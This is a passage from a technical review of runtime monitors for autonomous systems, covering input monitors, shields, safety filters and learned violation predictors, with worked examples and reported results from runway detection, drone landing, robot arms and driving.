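Dario and colleagues used the counting version to evaluate their three monitors: the check of the landing cone, the image statistics and the activation boxes. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Each test image showed one runway and counted as an error if the detector missed it or drew a box where there was no runway. The monitors ran in series, so an image had to pass all of them.

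The table gives each measure as a percentage of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Landing cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
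| Activation boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Cone and statistics | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Cone and boxes | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Statistics and boxes | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The three monitors together caught nearly half of these errors, leaving undetected errors on 10.5% of the images. They also rejected 39% of the images that the detector got right, or 31.1% of the whole test set.

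Most of the gain came from rejecting many images rather than from rejecting the right ones. The monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught 8.2 percentage points of errors. Predictions on the accepted images were still wrong 17.7% of the time. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which Dario and colleagues see as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But monitors that rejected images at random would also catch largely different errors. On these images, adding the statistics to the other two monitors didn't lower the error rate among accepted images.

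About half of the lost availability comes from rejecting images taken outside the landing cone. These rejections are correct under the design rules, and an operator who stayed inside the cone would have fewer of them and lose less availability.

The researchers then added five kinds of damage to the test images, at three strengths each. They ran the image statistics and the activation boxes on these images, but not the cone, which can't detect such damage.

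| Damage | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 11.5 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 46.6 |
| Heavy fog | 28.4 | 0.9 | 67.2 | 95.6 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 11.2 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 99.8 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 100 |

Residual hazard was zero in six of the 15 conditions, but in all six the monitors rejected practically every image. With light noise, the safety gain of 0.319 and the availability cost of 0.679 together account for nearly every image, so turning the detector off would have done as well. The lower availability cost under heavy noise is not an improvement, because the detector got so few of those images right that rejecting them lost few correct predictions.

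Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved with these monitors is still "insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems". The monitors were simple examples meant to illustrate the three types, so stronger ones could do better. Dario and colleagues also judged each image separately. A landing system receives many images a second, so rejecting one frame may have little effect, but a long run of rejections would be a serious problem.

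### From single frames to accidents

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues show how much the assessment of a monitor can change when an experiment follows the system over time. In their simulation, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A monitor checks for low image contrast and boxes that appear suddenly, and any alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. The researchers made 53 runs with different image faults and scored the same monitor in two ways.

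| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When measured frame by frame, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and lost few frames to false alarms. But it prevented only half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because the response to a false alarm in a single frame took away the rest of the journey. Many of the errors that the monitor caught would not have led to a collision anyway.

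*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) measures the quality of the final decision. A drone in trouble over a city photographs the ground from about 50 metres. A neural network labels each pixel with a category such as road, building or tree, and the system ranks possible landing zones. The monitor checks the highest-ranked zone first and moves down the list until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone turns off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

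Each zone has a true hazard between 0 and 1. A zone with any road, car or building in it gets a 1, and other zones get at most 0.5, with low vegetation the safest and trees the most dangerous. The monitor's contribution is

safety gain = hazard of the zone chosen without it − hazard of the zone chosen with it

The basic monitor runs the network again on a full-resolution picture of the zone. A stricter one also rejects a zone if the network's output makes both a safe and an unsafe label plausible for any pixel. The strictest version adds Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers tested the monitors on 70 photographs, both unaltered and with five kinds of damage.

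| Images | Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | basic | 82% | 11% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| Unaltered | strictest | 91% | 21% | 0.132 | 36.4 s |
| Shifted pixels | basic | 70% | 14% | 0.134 | 2.3 s |
| Shifted pixels | strictest | 82% | 27% | 0.053 | 42.2 s |
| Changed brightness | basic | 86% | 17% | 0.144 | 0.6 s |
| Changed brightness | stricter | 93% | 25% | 0.164 | 0.8 s |
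| Motion blur | basic | 94% | 51% | 0.026 | 0.6 s |

With shifted pixels, the strictest monitor recognised more of the unsafe zones than the basic one but achieved less than half the safety gain. It also rejected nearly twice as many of the safe zones, and each such rejection sends the drone to a worse zone or triggers the parachute, which may come down on a road. A false alarm is therefore a safety problem in an emergency landing, whereas the runway experiment counts it only as lost availability. The stricter monitor did help when the brightness changed, so the benefit of a higher detection rate can outweigh the harm from false alarms, but the detection and false-alarm rates alone don't show when it does.

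All the monitors improved the average landing. On unaltered images, the network's choice was already 0.502 less hazardous than the parachute, and the basic monitor raised the difference to 0.646. The study is a partial test because it scores the chosen zone in a photograph and doesn't simulate the flight there. The safety gain therefore doesn't account for the 42 seconds of computing time, which a failing drone may not have.

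### How many false alarms a system can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate when acting on alarms is better than ignoring them. They studied simulated robot arms whose policies follow written instructions. When an alarm sounds, an operator stops the arm, resets the scene and starts again. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while stopping a good one wastes a reset and requires another attempt. The two effects balance at a false-alarm rate of

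*f*\* = *p* / (1 − *p*) · *d* · *c* · (*T* − *t*) / *F*

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* is the share of failures that set off an alarm, and *c* is the cost of one step. A failed attempt ends at step *T* if there is no alarm, and at step *t* on average if there is one. *F* is the net cost of a false alarm.

The researchers set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt, 97 steps, at 0.1. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. For one policy, it detected 87.9% of the failures, at step 133 on average instead of step 220. With *p* = 0.137 and *F* = 1.24, this gives

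*f*\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × (0.1 / 97) × 87 / 1.24 = 0.010

Intervening on the monitor's alarms would have saved resources only if fewer than 1.0% of good attempts had triggered false alarms, but 7.25% did. As a result, each completed task used about 28% more resources than it would have with no interventions. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3% of good attempts, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms.

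The usual measures did not reveal this. Across several policies and monitors, the monitors passed 61 of 75 tests of detection and timing, but none of the 15 tests of whether acting on their alarms was better than doing nothing. One reason is that every failure in the data was an attempt that ran out of time. Counting steps therefore separated failed attempts from successful ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but only once it was too late for an intervention to help.

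What an alarm could achieve also depended on the response. The researchers restored the simulation to many points before each failure and tried again from there. For one policy, 14 of 66 failures had a point from which continuing would probably succeed. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go of the object if necessary and pulls back, raised this to 34. For a deliberately weakened policy, the same script lowered the number from 51 of 87 failures to 41.

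These results assume that a failure leads only to lost time and another attempt. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent that damage. By the same formula, a monitor could then raise false alarms on up to about 11% of good attempts and still be worth using, so the monitor with a 7.25% rate would be worth using.

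## Monitoring actions: shields, safety filters and learned predictors

An action monitor can prevent a failure because it checks each action before the agent carries it out. A monitor that detects when a robot arm has stopped making progress can only cut a failure short. To check an action, an action monitor has to predict what the action could lead to. Shields and safety filters calculate this from a model of the world, while learned predictors estimate it from earlier episodes, including some that ended in failure.

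Shielding grew out of the Simplex architecture, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. An agent that learns by trial and error will try some harmful actions. Developers can penalise accidents in the reward, but the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will never choose an unsafe action.

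### How a shield decides

To build a shield, engineers need a model of the world and a set of forbidden states, such as collisions. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each and every outcome an action can have. A state is dangerous if events could force the agent into a forbidden state whatever it does. An algorithm finds these states by working backwards:

1. It starts with the forbidden states as the dangerous set.
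2. It adds every state in which each available action has at least one outcome in the dangerous set.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more states to add.

The remaining states form the safe set *W*, which game theorists call the winning region. In a state *s*, the shield allows

{*a* : every possible outcome of *a* in *s* lies in *W*}

Every state in *W* has at least one such action, because step 2 removed the states that had none. An agent that starts in *W* can therefore stay there indefinitely.

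Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 14 metres away. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the shield checks its actions every 0.5 seconds. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*² / (2 × 5) metres, which is 10 metres at the car's current speed, so its state is safe. The shield compares two actions.

| Action for the next 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Gap left | Gap needed to stop | Verdict |
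|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 9 m | 10 m | block |
| Brake | 7.5 m/s | 9.6 m | 5.6 m | allow |

Holding speed would not cause a collision within the next half-second. The shield blocks it because no later action could then prevent one.

The backward algorithm finds the stopping distance without the formula. At 10 m/s, its first round marks every gap below 4.4 metres as dangerous, because the car would hit the obstacle within half a second even if it braked. The next three rounds raise the limit to 7.5, 9.4 and 10 metres. The limit then stays at 10 metres because the braking car stops after two seconds.

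When an action has several possible outcomes, the worst one determines whether the action counts as safe. Könighofer and colleagues describe a delivery drone that flies between buildings in wind that can push it off course. In one position next to a building, flying either north or east could end in a crash, so the position counts as dangerous even if the wind usually doesn't push the drone off course.

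A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which works only with learning algorithms that accept such a list. A post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action, and engineers can add it to almost any agent. During training, they have to credit the reward to the action the shield carried out, not the one the agent proposed. Otherwise, if a self-driving car proposes holding its speed near an obstacle and the shield brakes instead, the car would learn that holding speed there is harmless.

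### Safety filters for continuous actions

Braking force and steering angle can take any value in a range, so a shield can't check the options one by one. Engineers can instead use a safety filter, which changes the proposed action as little as necessary. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive in the states the system may occupy and negative elsewhere. For the car, *h* can be the spare stopping distance, with *d* for the gap and *b* for the braking rate:

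*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*)

The filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. As *h* approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, and it never becomes negative. For a proposed acceleration *u*, the spare distance changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/*b*. The condition then becomes

*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

At 10 m/s and 14 metres, *h* is 4. With *α* = 1 per second, *u* can be at most 5 × (0.4 − 1) = −3, so the car must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. If the policy proposes to hold speed, the filter brakes at 3 m/s², but it changes nothing if the policy proposes braking at 4 m/s². The filter starts braking at a gap of 20 metres and requires full braking only when no spare distance is left. The shield lets the car hold its speed until the gap falls below 15 metres, and then allows only braking.

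When an action has several components, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest permitted action. The hard part is finding a suitable *h*, because meeting the condition must never take more than the brakes or motors can deliver. The car's function is suitable, since the required braking never exceeds 5 m/s² while *h* is positive. The mathematics also applies only to a filter that acts continuously, so a computer that updates the brakes at intervals needs an extra margin.

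### Limits on risk

A shield that considers only the worst case can block nearly everything. If any sensor might fail at any moment, no action is completely safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore introduced probabilistic shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their model gives a probability for each outcome, and the shield computes

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *R*(*s*′)

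where *R*(*s*′) is the lowest probability of reaching a forbidden state from *s*′ that any later behaviour could achieve. Suppose an action leads to a state with a risk of 0.01 nine times in ten, and otherwise to one with a risk of 0.5. Its own risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks it. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield in Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, allows the least risky one.

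Designers usually limit the risk over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission. Even a 0.1% risk of an accident per step becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 steps, and near certainty over enough steps.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole episode. In an example by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses four times between a harmless action A and an action B that causes an accident one time in ten. The risk limit for the episode is 10%. At every step, choosing B once and A from then on carries a 10% risk, so a shield without memory allows B each time. An agent that always picks B has a 34% chance of an accident (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34).

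In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield, even one with memory, can enforce a limit between 0 and 1 on the probability of an unsafe outcome without interfering with some policies that already respect it. In an example like the one in their proof, a coin toss sends a drone along one of two routes, each with a safe action and an action that always ends in a crash, and the permitted crash probability is 50%. A policy that crashes on only one route respects the limit, but one that crashes on both does not. The shield observes only the route the drone is on, so it can't distinguish these two policies. If it blocks the fatal action, it may be interfering with a policy that respects the limit. If it allows the fatal action on both routes, a policy that takes it on both will always crash.

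Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on the other route, so the total risk can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as unsafely as possible, and in their experiments it permitted only what an ordinary worst-case shield would. They also build shields from recorded behaviour, adding one permitted choice at a time as long as the total risk stays within the limit. Such a shield can keep learning in operation, but it must wait until an episode ends to permit anything new, because updating it during an episode can let unsafe policies through.

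### Models learned from data

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities in the model. They can estimate them from data, but an estimate from few samples can be badly wrong. If an action leads to no accidents in ten trials, the estimated risk is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 31%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the interval extends to 0.4%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build this uncertainty into the shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They compute an interval for every probability and assume the worst values within it. The intervals all contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and when they do, every policy that the shield permits respects the risk limit.

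Their shield also keeps a budget, which is the probability of an accident that it can still permit. In the example with actions A and B, the budget starts at 10%. Choosing B uses all of it, so only A remains. Along with each action, the agent must specify how to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. This avoids the conflict in the coin-toss example because the agent assigns the whole budget to one route before the toss, so the shield doesn't have to estimate what would have happened on the other.

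The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks, with from 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples. The new shields met that level, but earned less reward with few samples because they relied on worst-case assumptions. For one version of the game Pac-Man, the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. Each measured safety rate comes from only 15 episodes per training run, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment. The method also needs a simulator where engineers can try every action in every state, including the harmful ones.

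### Shields that do not stall the agent

Most shields enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. They would allow a car to stay still forever, because it would never hit anything. They don't enforce liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens, for example that a robot reaches its charging station.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that enforces both. An adjustable setting controls how much the shield raises the probability of actions that lead towards the goal. At a low setting, the robot follows its learned policy almost unchanged and visits the charging station only occasionally. An operator can raise the setting when the battery runs low. The shield needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The researchers demonstrated it on a robot in a small grid world.

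An agent can also get stuck because an assumption in the model turns out to be false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump. The pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, every action breaks a rule, so the original shield has no action it can allow.

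The researchers' system checks the assumptions while the agent runs. When one fails, it pauses the agent, searches for a weaker set of rules that the agent can still satisfy, and builds a new shield from them. For the mine, it changed the first rule so that the pump has to run at high water only if there is no methane. The table shows results for conditions that break the assumption. Rewards closer to zero are better.

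| Controller | Episodes that satisfy the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learned agent, fixed shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learned agent, self-repairing shield | 100% | −765 |

The self-repairing shield kept to its weakened rules with little loss of reward, but those rules allow the mine to flood while methane is present. The software chose between these two hazards without an engineer, though its changes are readable, so an engineer can review them. Repairs can be slow when there are many rules.

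### What a shield requires

The proof behind a shield applies only to its model. The shield for the braking car allows it to hold 10 m/s at a gap of 15 metres, which leaves 10 metres to stop. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3.5 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s, even though it obeyed the shield throughout.

Errors in the measured state have a similar effect. If the true gap is 14 metres but the sensor reports 15.5, the shield will also let the car hold its speed, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can subtract it from every measurement. A camera network's errors have no known limit, and the worst ones tend to occur in conditions its developers did not foresee. A shield for a camera-based agent therefore depends on the input monitors that check its perception.

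Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement-learning researchers have rarely used shields, despite a well-developed theory. To build a shield, someone has to write a model of the task in a specialised language, state the forbidden behaviour in formal logic, and write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. Their software library, TempestPy, connects shields to standard training tools and generates the models automatically for a family of grid worlds. For any other task, the user still has to write the model, though it can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. The best current methods handle models with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues expect real applications to need far more.

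### Writing specifications with example images

A rule such as "the gripper must not hold the object" is hard to state in terms of pixels. The usual solution is to train a separate detector for "holding", which can fail too. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative, Embedding Temporal Logic, in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. An engineer supplies example images of the condition, and a pretrained network turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The condition counts as true when the current camera image's embedding **z** is close enough to one of the examples **g**:

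min ‖**z** − **g**‖ ≤ *ε*

Engineers can then combine such conditions with words like "always", "eventually" and "until". In one example, the rule is that the object must always be ungrasped, and *ε* is 0.409. Over four successive frames, the distance to the nearest example image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last frame, where the robot has grasped the object, breaks the rule because its distance exceeds *ε*.

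The researchers chose *ε* from labelled episodes, either to balance the two kinds of error or, with conformal prediction, to miss few true cases. In a simple navigation task, the monitor recognised 83% of the moments at the goal with the first method and 93% with the second, but its precision fell from 87% to 79%.

On three simulated tasks for robot arms, the monitor had an average F1 score of 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of true cases found. Two detectors of unfamiliar images reached 0.79 and 0.75. The F1 score for sorting coloured blocks was only 0.59. On recordings of real robots, the monitor reached 0.81 and found the correct order of the steps in four of five episodes. It failed on the other episode, whose steps were too similar in the pretrained network's representation. A small vision-language model from 2024 reached 0.39, but current models may do much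 better.

This logic replaces hand-written conditions but not the world model. It evaluates camera images, so in the example it reports the grasp only after it happens. To block the grasp beforehand, a monitor would also have to predict the image an action will produce.

### SMARLA: predicting violations without a world model

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts whether an episode will end in a safety violation from the agent's own estimates of future reward. It works with Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates a Q-value for every action. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value. If an accident reduces the agent's reward, the Q-values should fall as an accident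 becomes likely.

The monitor works as follows:

1. It divides the Q-value of every action by a constant *d* and rounds up. States with the same rounded values form a group.
2. It records which groups the agent has visited so far in the episode.
3. A random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on safe and unsafe episodes, estimates the probability of a violation from this record.
4. It raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around that probability reaches 50%.

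With *d* = 5, for example, a state with Q-values of −42, −44 and −47 has the rounded values −8, −8 and −9. A state with −41, −43 and −46 has the same rounded values, so the monitor treats the two alike. In one task, this grouping reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups, which made the patterns easier to learn.

The confidence interval is the average of the trees' predictions plus or minus 1.96*σ*/√*m*, where *σ* is their standard deviation and *m* is the number of trees. If 100 trees predict 0.45 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the upper end is 0.51 and the monitor raises an alarm. The interval measures only how much the trees' predictions vary. Adding trees makes it narrower, even though they provide no new information about the episode.

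The researchers tested SMARLA on 1,000 episodes of each of three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a violation occurs if the cart moves too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car must build momentum to climb out of a valley without crossing the left edge. In the highway task, a car must drive fast through traffic without colliding.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
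|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes used for training | 215 of 2,200 | 279 of 2,200 | 222 of 4,000 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| Safe episodes with a false alarm | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average steps left before the violation | 104 | 74 | 3 |

The results for the two simpler tasks are excellent. On the highway, SMARLA missed a third of the collisions, and roughly half of its alarms were false. The paper's precision for this task is still 96%, because it is an average over safe and unsafe verdicts, weighted by their number, and 94% of the episodes were safe. The warnings also came late, with only one step left in the worst case. Counting how often the agent visited each group made the verdicts more accurate late in an episode but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

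Engineers can trade warning time for fewer false alarms by raising an alarm only when the lower end of the interval reaches 50%. In Cart-Pole, this removed all 11 false alarms and delayed the average alarm by 16 steps. The researchers let every episode run to its end, so the experiments don't show whether acting on an alarm would have prevented the violation.

SMARLA works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions and always choose the same one in the same state. Many robot policies output continuous movements and have no Q-values. The monitor also needs examples of unsafe episodes. For a real car, that would mean a few hundred collisions, so developers would have to use a simulator. Because Q-values are the agent's own estimates, they may look normal until the accident if the agent wrongly predicts a high reward in an unfamiliar situation.

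### Later predictors

Later systems predict violations without Q-values. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) describes failure detectors in robotics that learn from the moments when a person had to take over. Other monitors learn a simple world model from recorded behaviour, an approach between those of a shield and SMARLA.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that an agent controlled by a large language model will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. The system then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recordings of its behavior. In one set of recordings, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 transitions,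 a probability of 17%. The system adds a small constant to the count of every physically possible transition, so that an event missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. It uses these transition probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe.

The method works with any kind of policy, including those with continuous actions, because it needs only the sequence of states. In simulated driving, its earliest warning came 15.8 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. Unlike the SMARLA experiments, the tests with household agents also measured the effect of intervening. When the monitor responded to a warning by prompting the agent again, unsafe behaviour fell by 65% and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it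 was prompted again.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies a similar model to the action that an agent proposes. In 85% of steps, fixed rules determine how the action would change the agent's safety state, and a language model does so in the rest. The monitor then uses a table prepared for that category of task to look up the probability of a violation within the next few steps. If the probability is too high, the monitor can block the action, warn the agent, suggest a safer alternative or ask a person to approve. The paper reports that the whole check takes under 0.001 milliseconds, but this can apply only to the steps that the rules handle, because calling a language model takes far longer.

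## How judging an action differs from judging an input

An unfamiliar camera image can lead to a safe action, and an ordinary image can lead to a dangerous one. A warehouse robot can meet all four combinations:

| | Safe action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The robot drives along a clear aisle. | A pallet hides part of the aisle, as on most days, and the robot keeps its speed. |
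| Unfamiliar input | The floor has a new colour, and the robot drives along the clear aisle as usual. | A collapsed shelf blocks the aisle, and the robot drives into it. |

A monitor that checks only whether inputs are familiar would raise a false alarm over the new floor and miss the danger behind the pallet. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) stress in *Can you trust your Agent?* that an unknown situation does not by itself imply a harmful decision. Their experiments showed that it is hard to tell harmless unknowns from potentially harmful ones.

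Judging actions also seems to differ from judging inputs in other ways. Several of these depend more on how the system uses a model's output than on whether that output is a label or an action.

### Resemblance to data, or consequences in the world

The pallet comes from an example by Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*. The robot moves at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres:

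stopping distance = 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

Only 0.8 metres of the aisle are reliably clear, so a monitor should reject the action however confident the policy is. The calculation compares what the action would cause with what the designers accept, and it uses no training data.

Some monitors for classifiers don't measure resemblance either. Error predictors estimate whether an input lies in the model scope, and they can reject a familiar image. But an error still means something different for a prediction than for an action. A runway image has one correct set of corners, whatever the aircraft does next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent's observations have no such labels, because many policies can be equally good. A robot may pass an obstacle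 on the left or on the right, and whether going left is safe depends partly on its later actions.

An action monitor therefore needs a forecast, and forecasts tend to be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, so resemblance to the training data matters here too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a safety filter that also checks whether the futures it predicts are out-of-distribution. The filter uses conformal prediction on whole episodes to set the limit on uncertainty.

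### Errors that compound

An agent's mistake can change what it observes next, whereas a classifier that sorts unrelated photographs gets the same kind of input after a mistake. If a car trained on a careful driver's recordings drifts towards the kerb, its camera may show a view that the recordings never included, which makes another steering error more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that an agent picks a different action from the expert with probability *ε* in the situations the expert meets. An episode has *T* steps, and each step costs at most 1. The probability of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most *εT*, and leaving it costs at most *T*, so

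extra cost ≤ *εT* · *T* = *εT*²

With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 10, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would make on average *εT* = 0.1 mistakes on 100 unrelated photographs. This hundredfold difference is a worst case, but Ross and Bagnell had earlier constructed a task in which the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

The growth depends on whether the agent can recover. If *ε* is instead the error rate in the situations the agent itself meets, the bound becomes *uεT*, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *u* is small when the expert can get back on track within a few steps, but it can be as large as *T*, which restores the quadratic bound. To lower the error rate in these situations, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, in which the agent acts, the expert records what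 it would have done in each situation, and the developers retrain the agent on all the data collected so far.

A monitor can limit the cost in a similar way. If it always returned the agent to familiar states within five steps of a mistake, the expected cost in the example would be roughly 0.001 × 100 × 5 = 0.5. For an agent, raising an alarm a few steps late can therefore matter more than a slightly lower detection rate.

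Later work shows that quadratic growth is not inevitable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions, even if it can question the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found assumptions that suffice. They consider an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and an agent that uses one policy at every step, chosen from a set Π that includes the expert's. With *n* demonstrations and the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective, the extra cost is at most about

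*T* · log|Π| / *n*

If the agent has a probability *δ* of departing from the expert's path anywhere in the episode, the extra cost is at most *δT*. The usual analysis has *T*² in place of *T* because it controls errors step by step instead of over the whole episode.

In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward kept on a fixed scale, longer episodes did not make the imitation worse. Imitation error can still grow quadratically with episode length if the agent must learn a separate policy for each step, or if the expert acts partly at random.

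Robots that choose continuous movements can do much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in systems where small disturbances die out. The proof covers agents whose action is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. Agents that sample from several possible movements, or commit to a sequence of four or eight actions at a time, did better in the paper's simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent the exponential growth. How fast errors compound depends on the task, the training method and the form of the policy, so *εT*² does not predict any particular robot's error.

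### Changes that no single observation reveals

An agent can also fail because its surroundings respond differently to its actions. Suppose a car at 10 m/s brakes for half a second. On a dry road it slows to 7.5 m/s, and on a wet one to 8.25 m/s. Both speeds are ordinary, and the camera image may look the same. A monitor can detect the change only by comparing the speed before braking, the action and the speed after.

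The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, designed early tests for changes in the dynamics and detected the changes from prediction errors over a sequence. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sensory anomalies, which change only what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics. For images, "semantic" refers instead to new content. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) adds that an agent can reach an unfamiliar state even when the dynamics are unchanged, such as when someone pushes a robot arm into an odd position.

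The detector that Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023 looks for changed dynamics as follows:

1. Five networks learn from normal episodes to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each outputs a bell curve, not a single value.
2. During operation, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network.
3. It compares these 1,000 predictions with what happens and combines the differences into a score.
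4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on other normal episodes.

This works best for large, sudden changes. Nasvytis and colleagues constructed a subtler fault, in which the noise stays equally strong but its values become correlated over time. For example, errors of +1, −1, −1, +1 might become +1, +1, −1, −1. A smudged lens similarly causes systematic errors instead of random ones. No single error is unusual, and in the simplest test the one-step detector scored an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level.

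Their own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over the last ten steps. It reached 0.89 and 0.83 in that test and was the best of four detectors in 30 of 32 settings with this kind of fault. But when severe random noise disturbed the actions in Cart-Pole, DEXTER reached only 0.55, while the one-step detector reached 0.98. With minor noise, DEXTER did better, reaching 0.75 against 0.66. Because DEXTER reads only observations, its results show that an input monitor with a memory can detect some changes in the dynamics.

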